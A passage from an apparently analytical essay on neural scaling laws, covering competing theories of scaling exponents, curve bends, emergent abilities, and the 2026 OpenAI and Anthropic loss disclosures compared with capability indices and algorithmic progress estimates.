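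The predictions for training time are worse. If a language model has to encounter a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, D tokens teach it about D^(1/s) skills, and the data exponent is (s − 1)/s. The refitted Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348 then implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the measured value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, notes that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The theory also predicts a size exponent of zero when s = 1, roughly the value for word frequencies, so skills would have to become rare faster than words do.

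The geometry of the data can produce the power law that the skills theory assumes. In simplified linear models, Bahri and colleagues break the function to be learned into components and rank them by importance. If the data lie on a smooth surface, the components' importance typically falls as a power law, with an exponent that depends on d. Adding up the components the model hasn't learned is then the same calculation as adding up its missing skills. So the power law in skill frequencies need not come from anything specific to language.

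*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a cause specific to text. It predicts the data exponent from two properties of a body of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely match the results of training GPT-2 and Llama-style models on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. Predicting an exponent this way is a harder test than fitting one afterwards. The match suggests that another domain would have its own exponent, set by the statistics of its data.

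### Superposition and softmax

Other theorists think the exponents come mostly from the network. A language model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally, usually a few thousand. The model has to represent many more words and concepts than that, so their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trace part of the loss to this overlap.

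Each feature corresponds to a direction in m-dimensional space, where m is the model's width. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. When a model uses far more than m directions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. These overlaps cause errors, and the resulting loss is also proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

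Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a toy network that had to reconstruct combinations of 10,240 features. They made the features' frequencies fall exponentially, as a power law, or linearly. When they adjusted training to discourage superposition, the network ignored rare features, and its loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss followed a power law in all three cases, with an exponent near 1. But when the frequencies are very uneven, with s above about 1.5, the exponent depends on the data again.

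They then examined four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token representations fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the prediction but slightly low. However, wider models are usually deeper too, so a fit against width alone also includes some of the benefit of depth.

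Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more mechanisms and combine them in one formula, where ℓ is the number of layers:

L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

The depth term is based on the assumption that layers mostly do similar work and average out one another's errors. The data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, softmax makes the training signal weaken as a power law, so learning slows down in the same way whatever the data. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports the same one-third exponent in toy models whenever at least one softmax layer produces sharply peaked outputs. Transformers also use softmax in their attention layers, which determine what earlier context the model uses, so the mechanism could apply well beyond text.

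A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth each grow as N^(1/3), so the size exponent is also one-third. With the best split between size and data, the compute exponent is one-sixth (0.167), close to the 0.178 that Pearce and Song calculated from Chinchilla. Liu and Gore fitted the training-time exponent in four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

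Different data should then change the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents. That is hard to reconcile with the compute exponents of 0.10 to 0.19 that Henighan and colleagues fitted for images, video and mathematics, though flaws in the early methods may account for some of the spread. Liu and Gore suggest that the data determines the exponent early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and that softmax determines it later. The statistics of language predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training, but the exponent is closer to one-third later in training.

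Liu and Gore also conclude that pretraining may be limited by training steps rather than unique text, so developers could keep improving a model by reusing a sufficiently large and varied dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments support this only up to a point. A few passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but after dozens of passes, further repetition added almost nothing. If the network sets the exponent, a new design might improve it. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives one-half as the most optimistic estimate of the exponent for compute. Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute instead of 64 times.

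### What would count against each theory

| Explanation | Forecast for a new domain | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | A power law if the target varies smoothly, with a smaller exponent for data of higher dimension | An exponent clearly below 4/d |
| Skills | A power law only if skill frequencies follow one | A power-law loss where skill frequencies do not follow one |
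| Statistics of language | An exponent specific to each body of text | A measured exponent far from the one calculated from the text |
| Superposition | Loss from limited width falls as 1/m for most data | An exponent for width that changes with moderately uneven feature frequencies |
| Softmax | A data exponent of one-third once predictions are sharply peaked | Large, well-trained models with peaked predictions and a different exponent |

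Some of these tests are more practical than others. Researchers can't yet list a model's skills independently, and their estimates of intrinsic dimension become unreliable above about 20, while language's seems to be higher than that. The softmax theory is the easiest to prove wrong because it predicts one number for many kinds of data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether power laws come from the data, which is to train models on sequences ranging from simple artificial ones to natural language and see how the scaling law changes with complexity. Liu and Gore count the paper among the studies arguing that power laws can appear even when the data contain none.

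Several of these mechanisms may operate at once. They depend on different conditions and most are not specific to text, so I expect something like a power law in many new domains, but these theories give little reason to assume that the exponent will be the same as for text.

### Carrying a law from one dataset to another

In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the data affects scaling laws. Reversible changes, such as multiplying the numbers that represent the input by an invertible matrix, had almost no effect on the curves for text, images or speech. This is because a reversible change loses no information, so any predictor that worked on the original data can work on the new version by first undoing the change.

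That argument holds only if the network can learn to undo the change. Encryption is reversible too, but a model trained on well-encrypted text would learn almost nothing. Han and colleagues' proof that model size matters in the same way covers only linear and smooth changes.

Other changes destroyed information, for example by merging similar tokens. For these they propose

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

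where ρ is the fraction of the useful information that survives, and ν, κ and μ are constants for the type of change. If ρ = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If ρ is smaller, the model needs more data to reach a given loss, and the irreducible loss itself rises, so no amount of damaged data can make up for what is missing.

The most ambitious test was to predict scaling on hospital discharge summaries from a law fitted to web text. Han and colleagues treated the summaries as web text with some of the information removed. To estimate ρ, they compressed both collections with gzip, a file-compression program. After compression, the formulaic summaries were 54% as large as an equal amount of web text, so the researchers set ρ to 0.54.

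| | Web text | Predicted for clinical notes | Measured on clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent, β | 0.330 | 0.321 | 0.325 |
| Irreducible loss | 2.80 | 4.00 | 4.41 |

The predicted exponent is within 2% of the measured one, but so is the original web-text exponent, so we can't tell from this test whether the formula predicts the exponent better than assuming it stays the same. The formula only multiplies the data term by a constant, which leaves its exponent, β, unchanged. The small predicted shift appears when Han and colleagues fit an ordinary Chinchilla formula to the predicted losses.

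The irreducible loss is a better test, and the prediction captured about three-quarters of its increase. But the prediction depended heavily on the estimate of ρ, and a simpler estimate based on vocabulary size would have given 3.56. The reasoning is also questionable, because repetitive text is normally easier to predict and should have a lower irreducible loss. This partial success therefore doesn't show that compressibility caused the rise.

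The exponents did change in other experiments. On hospital measurements with added noise, the data exponent fell from 0.28 to 0.19 as the noise increased. The softmax theory may not apply there, because noise makes confident predictions impossible. Han and colleagues say they predict data exponents to within 3%, but some of their errors are larger. For photographs with reduced detail, they predicted 0.225 and measured 0.197, an error of 14%.

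The method also can't be used to derive a scaling law for images from one for text, because no natural transformation turns one kind of data into the other. Han and colleagues doubt that it would work well from ordinary text to computer code. It may save a hospital some expensive experiments, but a developer can't use it to predict how an unfamiliar kind of data will scale.

### When the line bends

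Even the form of the curve is in dispute, because some measured curves don't fit a single power law. On arithmetic, for instance, performance can stay flat over a long range and then improve sharply. In double descent, the error falls, rises, and then falls again as the model or dataset grows.

Ethan Caballero and other researchers proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend it is

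y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/x₀)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error and a is its limit. The part of the error above a falls with exponent c₀ well below x₀ and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above x₀. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is, and each further bend adds another factor with three more constants.

A small invented example shows why this matters for forecasting. Suppose a developer trains models with 1 to 1,000 units of compute, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.3. Unknown to the developer, the curve bends at 10,000 units, after which the exponent is only 0.1. With f = 0.25, the losses are:

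| Compute | Straight-line forecast | Actual reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 (largest model measured) | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.040 |

At a million units, the actual loss is two and a half times the forecast. The developer would need about 10 billion units, or 10,000 times the planned compute, to reach the forecast loss. Yet the bend changes the loss of the largest measured model by less than one part in 100,000, so even a nearly perfect fit would not reveal it.

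A more flexible formula wouldn't fix this forecast, because the measurements are equally consistent with a bend at 10,000 units, a bend at a million, or no bend. The formula helps only if the data include part of the bend or the developer has another reason to expect one.

The theories suggest reasons why a power law might bend. Sharma and Kaplan describe data shaped like a pancake, whose thin dimension matters only once a model is large enough to resolve it. Beyond that size, the effective dimension rises and improvement slows. A bend can also speed up improvement. In Liu and Gore's account, the data exponent roughly doubles as training moves from its early to later stage.

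*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the bent curve to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Where the curve bends along one input can depend on the others. The formula can also describe results that get worse, as when a model trains too long on the same data or the learning rate is too high. Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than Chinchilla's formula or Muennighoff's version for repeated data.

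In one of their examples, the forecast stays accurate when several inputs are each ten times larger. But OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 worked across a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, using a simple power law and a floor. OpenAI could draw on years of experience with similar models trained on similar data. Developers in a new domain usually have only a few small models and a short stretch of the curve, so they have much less reason to trust a straight-line forecast.

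## Whether a lower loss means a more capable model

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but customers want a model that can do tasks such as repairing a program or summarizing a contract. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether developers can also use these forecasts to predict such abilities. The argument began over abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their main models, so outsiders can now compare loss with ability over more than three years of progress.

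### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did far better.

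Wei and colleagues examined the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it fell steadily, even among models that still scored at chance. They suspected that the scoring method partly explained the jumps in scores, since a sum with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. But scores on some multiple-choice tasks jumped too, so they thought the scoring method could not explain everything.

Today's leading models pass all these tests easily. The dispute still matters because developers can't prepare for new abilities they don't foresee.

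### How a smooth loss produces a sudden jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose the correct answer has k tokens and the model gives each one, in turn, a probability p. The chance of a completely correct answer is p^k. The loss on each token is −ln p, so

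chance of a correct answer = e^(−k × loss)

Even if the loss falls smoothly, this exponential stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. The table shows a made-up example with a ten-token answer, where the loss on each token starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a correct answer |
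|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.250 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 0.3 | 73% |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time. A researcher who looked only at whole answers would think the ability appeared at around 100 units of compute. Counting wrong tokens would show steady progress from the start.

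Schaeffer and colleagues found the same thing in real models. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they also found that the small models already did slightly better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The team also produced jumps in small image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

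This makes the jumps much less mysterious, but they still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the last column of the table is often the one users care about. The argument also offers a way to forecast that column. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4, according to its technical report. Before training finished, the company predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by extrapolating from models that used up to 1,000 times less compute. It extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which turns the exponential back into a power law.

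The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. A forecast would be most useful for problems like these, because it is easy to guess without a scaling law that a larger model will get better at something small models can already do.

On multiple-choice questions, a model can give the right option more and more probability and still choose a wrong one, as long as the wrong one remains more probable. Its score therefore also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

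### How often tasks scale predictably

Gadre and colleagues also tested ordinary tasks in their study of overtraining, and found that loss was closely related to average ability across many tasks. They could predict the average error of their largest models from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The average included only tasks on which even a small model did better than guessing.

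Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same group's results task by task in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, scaled predictably. On the others, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or improved too erratically or abruptly to extrapolate. Small changes to the set-up also mattered. For instance, measuring the loss on different text could change which of two training datasets looked better.

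The two results are compatible because averaging removes much of the noise. If each task's score is typically off by 3 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average over 46 tasks is typically off by less than half a point. A developer can therefore know that a larger model will be better overall without knowing whether it will be better at a particular task, such as legal reasoning.

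The 39% figure can't be applied to today's models, because none of the models studied had more than 7 billion parameters and some of the tasks were too hard for them. When small models perform at chance, their scores are noise, regardless of how larger models perform. But the finding does rule out the assumption that performance on every task tracks the loss.

### OpenAI's case for loss

In the essay of 22 November 2026 that made OpenAI's losses public, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that progress in AI is mostly progress in a single process, training a model to compress a very large body of data.

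Prediction and compression are equivalent. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so less likely tokens take more bits. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). The table assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

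| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

By this measure, the improvement from the first ChatGPT to a model that resolves open problems in mathematics amounts to shrinking a compressed file of OpenAI's code by less than a quarter.

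In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates latent abilities, which developers then draw out by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. GPT-4, for example, was good enough at reasoning in steps for OpenAI to see that the ability was worth training, and this led to the later reasoning models. On this view, reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but what it can achieve depends on the model it starts from.

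Loss also has a practical advantage over benchmarks, each of which is useful only for a limited range of models. The tests that people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most of today's tests. Loss on a fixed body of text remains useful across a wider range of models, until it gets close to its floor.

But OpenAI identified these thresholds only in hindsight. Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

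OpenAI may get there soon. Its newest internal model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures. If log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. We can use a trend in loss to estimate roughly when a model will reach the next level, but not which abilities it will have.

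Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't measure performance on any particular task, leaves out progress after pretraining, and is hard to compare between developers, who train and test on different data. The fourth limit is that nobody knows how close models are to the lowest possible loss, which also makes the theory hard to refute. If a tiny drop in loss near that unknown floor can bring a huge gain in ability, almost any pattern of new abilities is consistent with the theory.

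### Is the curve itself reliable?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve, on which the rest of the comparison depends, is partly an artefact of measurement. One possible source of error is the change of vocabulary from cl100k for GPT-4 to the larger o200k for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to have longer tokens, which are harder to predict.

Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens under the old scheme and 950 under the new one. A model that gives the passage the same total probability either way has a loss of 0.900 per token under the old scheme and 0.947 under the new. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart could hide some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be partly due to the change in tokens. The change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI later switched to shorter tokens.

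The small size of the test set is less of a problem than it sounds, because a different sample of code would shift every model's loss mostly in the same direction. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than the losses themselves. I would worry more that the test set consists of code, because a developer that trains on more or better code will lower its model's loss on the test even if the model gains little elsewhere.

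Microsoft has provided a partial check. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on the same held-out code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described this as similar to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens. For other developers, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, since a text has the same number of bytes however it is divided into tokens. They would still need to agree on a test set.

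### Measuring ability on one scale

Comparing loss with ability also requires a measure of ability that covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026. Individual benchmarks are usually too hard for the early models or too easy for the late ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

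score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from the results of many models. The models needn't all take the same tests, as long as they have enough tests in common to link their results. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

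For example, with a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 would get 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 12% on one of difficulty 150. A model at 150 would get 98% and 50%. The easier benchmark can hardly distinguish these two models from still better ones, but the harder one can, so the scale can continue upwards as models approach perfect scores on old tests.

A point on this scale has no natural meaning, so the step from 130 to 140 may not be as large in practice as the step from 150 to 160. The index also has the biases of its benchmarks, many of which use problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, so the index may overstate how much this training improves a model in general.

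### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had led OpenAI's 2020 study of language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss measures only the raw model, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

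The table combines these figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with Epoch AI's scores and 90% intervals for the same models. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
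| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by 0.002, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. The AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people measure AI. But the mismatches also appear on Epoch AI's index, which puts the models in the same order, with the intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 far apart. The three Claude models show the same problem, so it isn't peculiar to OpenAI's code or its choice of tokens.

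Loss alone therefore can't rank finished models. Kaplan raised this objection to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree to stop at certain levels of loss until they can better monitor their models.

The same table also contains some evidence for Pachocki. GPT-4.5 and o3 differ in more than their loss, since only o3 had large-scale reinforcement learning and writes out long reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because, like GPT-4.5, it answers directly. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored about 9 points higher on ECI and 10 points higher on AECI. This is only one pair, and part of the gain may have come from better training after pretraining. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model that answers directly, matched GPT-4.5's ECI score less than two months later.

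Models with a lower loss were more capable when their later training was roughly similar, but large-scale reinforcement learning outweighed the difference in loss when it wasn't.

### Two trends out of step

Loss and measured capability have also improved at different times. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat for more than the first year of this faster rise. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but the ECI score kept rising at about the same rate.

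Three of OpenAI's models show roughly how large the mismatch between loss and capability is. The loss of 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate because it comes from Microsoft's comparison.

| Step | Time between releases | Fall in loss | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3 | 25 months | about 0.01 | 21 points |
| o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 months | about 0.08 | 14 points |

The loss fell about eight times as far in the later period as in the earlier one, and in less time, but the index rose at nearly the same rate, about 11 points a year compared with 10. Neither change could have been used to predict the other.

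METR made the same comparison with all the models in OpenAI's chart. In its November analysis, the loss fell four to ten times as fast after the start of 2026 as before, depending on how one fits the trend. The factor of seven comes from METR's main fit. Neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, showed a matching acceleration. METR had expected one because it thinks loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

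Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered on 5 December. Models may differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens of output to work through a problem. Neither index limits the length of a model's output, so scores on both depend on the second skill as well as the first. If OpenAI mainly improved the second skill until 2025 and the first in 2026, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports.

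Learning to notice and repair mistakes could greatly improve a model's results on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It then completes the solution without a mistake 37% of the time. If better pretraining halves the error rate, the success rate rises to 61%. The model reaches the same rate if it instead learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, which can happen without any improvement in its predictions of ordinary text.

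Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for the Sonnets. It reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, 22 months after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.225 with an internal model only seven months later. Each of the last two drops is about 10%. METR agrees that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but finds the change less distinct than at OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

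### What the loss leaves out

If the hypothesis about output tokens is right, loss should be a good guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts a similar finding from OpenAI, that models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls.

If the other half of the hypothesis is right, the faster rise in the index since 2024 should be weak or absent on tests that leave little room for extended reasoning and tool use. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability and found that three accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. However, developers also began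 spending more compute on each answer in the same few months, so one can't credit reinforcement learning with the whole acceleration.

The timing also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's ECI scores did not speed up then, but began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. METR's report on Anthropic linked this speed-up to AI systems doing research, while nostalgebraist asks whether it came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did a year earlier. If so, ECI scores rise faster when a company adopts a new kind of training, and a forecast based on pretraining loss would miss the date each time.

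Loss predicts capability much better when the models all come from one company and one year. 机器之心 gives both the loss and the AECI score for seven Anthropic models from 2026, three of them unreleased.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
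| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. This supports Kaplan's view that loss is a far better guide to ability than total training compute. But the later models also benefited from newer methods, and sorting the seven by date alone would give nearly the same order.

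The size of the gains is less regular. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 2 points more than Opus 5.5 with a loss 0.006 lower. The second comparison is more informative because those two models entered the later stages of training at about the same time, so large differences in method are less likely. It fits the claim that a better base model gives a better finished model. A stricter test would apply the same reinforcement learning to several base models that differ only in their loss, then compare their final scores.

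## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

When a new model beats an old one, its developer has usually used more compute and better training methods. To estimate how much each contributed, researchers measure both in units of compute.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 10²⁵ FLOP. This year, with cleaner data and a better network design, the developer can reach the same loss with 10²⁴ FLOP. The new methods improve the model as much as ten times the compute would, so researchers say they have a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

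Developers rarely use such a gain to save money. The developer in this example trains its next model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the result is as good as the old methods would have produced with 10²⁷. Its effective compute has grown a hundredfold, with a factor of ten from chips and a factor of ten from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for half the growth.

The table shows what happens to the reducible loss, using Pearce and Song's exponent of 0.178 and setting the old model's loss to 1.

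| Training compute | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.66 | 0.44 |

If the developer buys the chips first, compute lowers the loss by 0.34 and the methods lower it by a further 0.22. If the methods come first, they lower it by 0.34 and compute lowers it by 0.22. The usual solution is to average over both orders, which gives each factor 0.28. This average is a Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors.

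The even split depends on the new methods being worth exactly ten times the compute at every scale, which isn't true of some of the most important methods.

### The first estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the standard estimate for the years 2012 to 2023. They gathered results from 231 language models on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a much older test collection. Then they took the Chinchilla formula and let both of its terms shrink with the model's publication date:

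L = (A/N^α)·e^(−g·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−h·t)

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better methods reduce the losses from limited model size and limited data. They dropped the irreducible loss because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. One can use g and h to calculate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same loss.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period. The combined gain is about 22 billion-fold, and growth in compute accounts for about 58% of it on a logarithmic scale.

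Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for particular pairs of models.

| Step | Larger models and datasets | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Scale accounted for an estimated 60–95% of the improvement, depending on the comparison. The share from better methods fell over time, probably because spending on compute rose sharply around 2018. The analysis found no sign that methods had begun to improve more slowly.

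These figures are less certain than they appear. No new model in the data matches an old one with 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less, so the total is an extrapolation. Researchers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a later analysis, Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. The study also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from methods that improve a model afterwards.

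Estimates of this kind can also depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute needed to classify photographs had fallen. It halved every 7.7 months for a model that gets 60% of them right, and every three weeks for one that gets 88% right. Early models could reach a very high threshold only with enormous amounts of compute, so the first few models to reach it with a practical amount make progress look extremely fast.

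### Taking the improvements out again

If methods have become 22,000 times more efficient, removing the improvements from a modern model should undo that gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with experiments called ablations. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

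Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Better activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position helped a little, while the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was only 7.9 times.

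Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for some improvements that their experiments left out. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each token), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together, the measured and estimated improvements account for a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

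They propose that the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, and about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017.

This follows directly from the difference in slope. Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) with the old method and B·C^(−b) with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute C′, where

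A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (A/B)^(1/a)·C^(b/a − 1)

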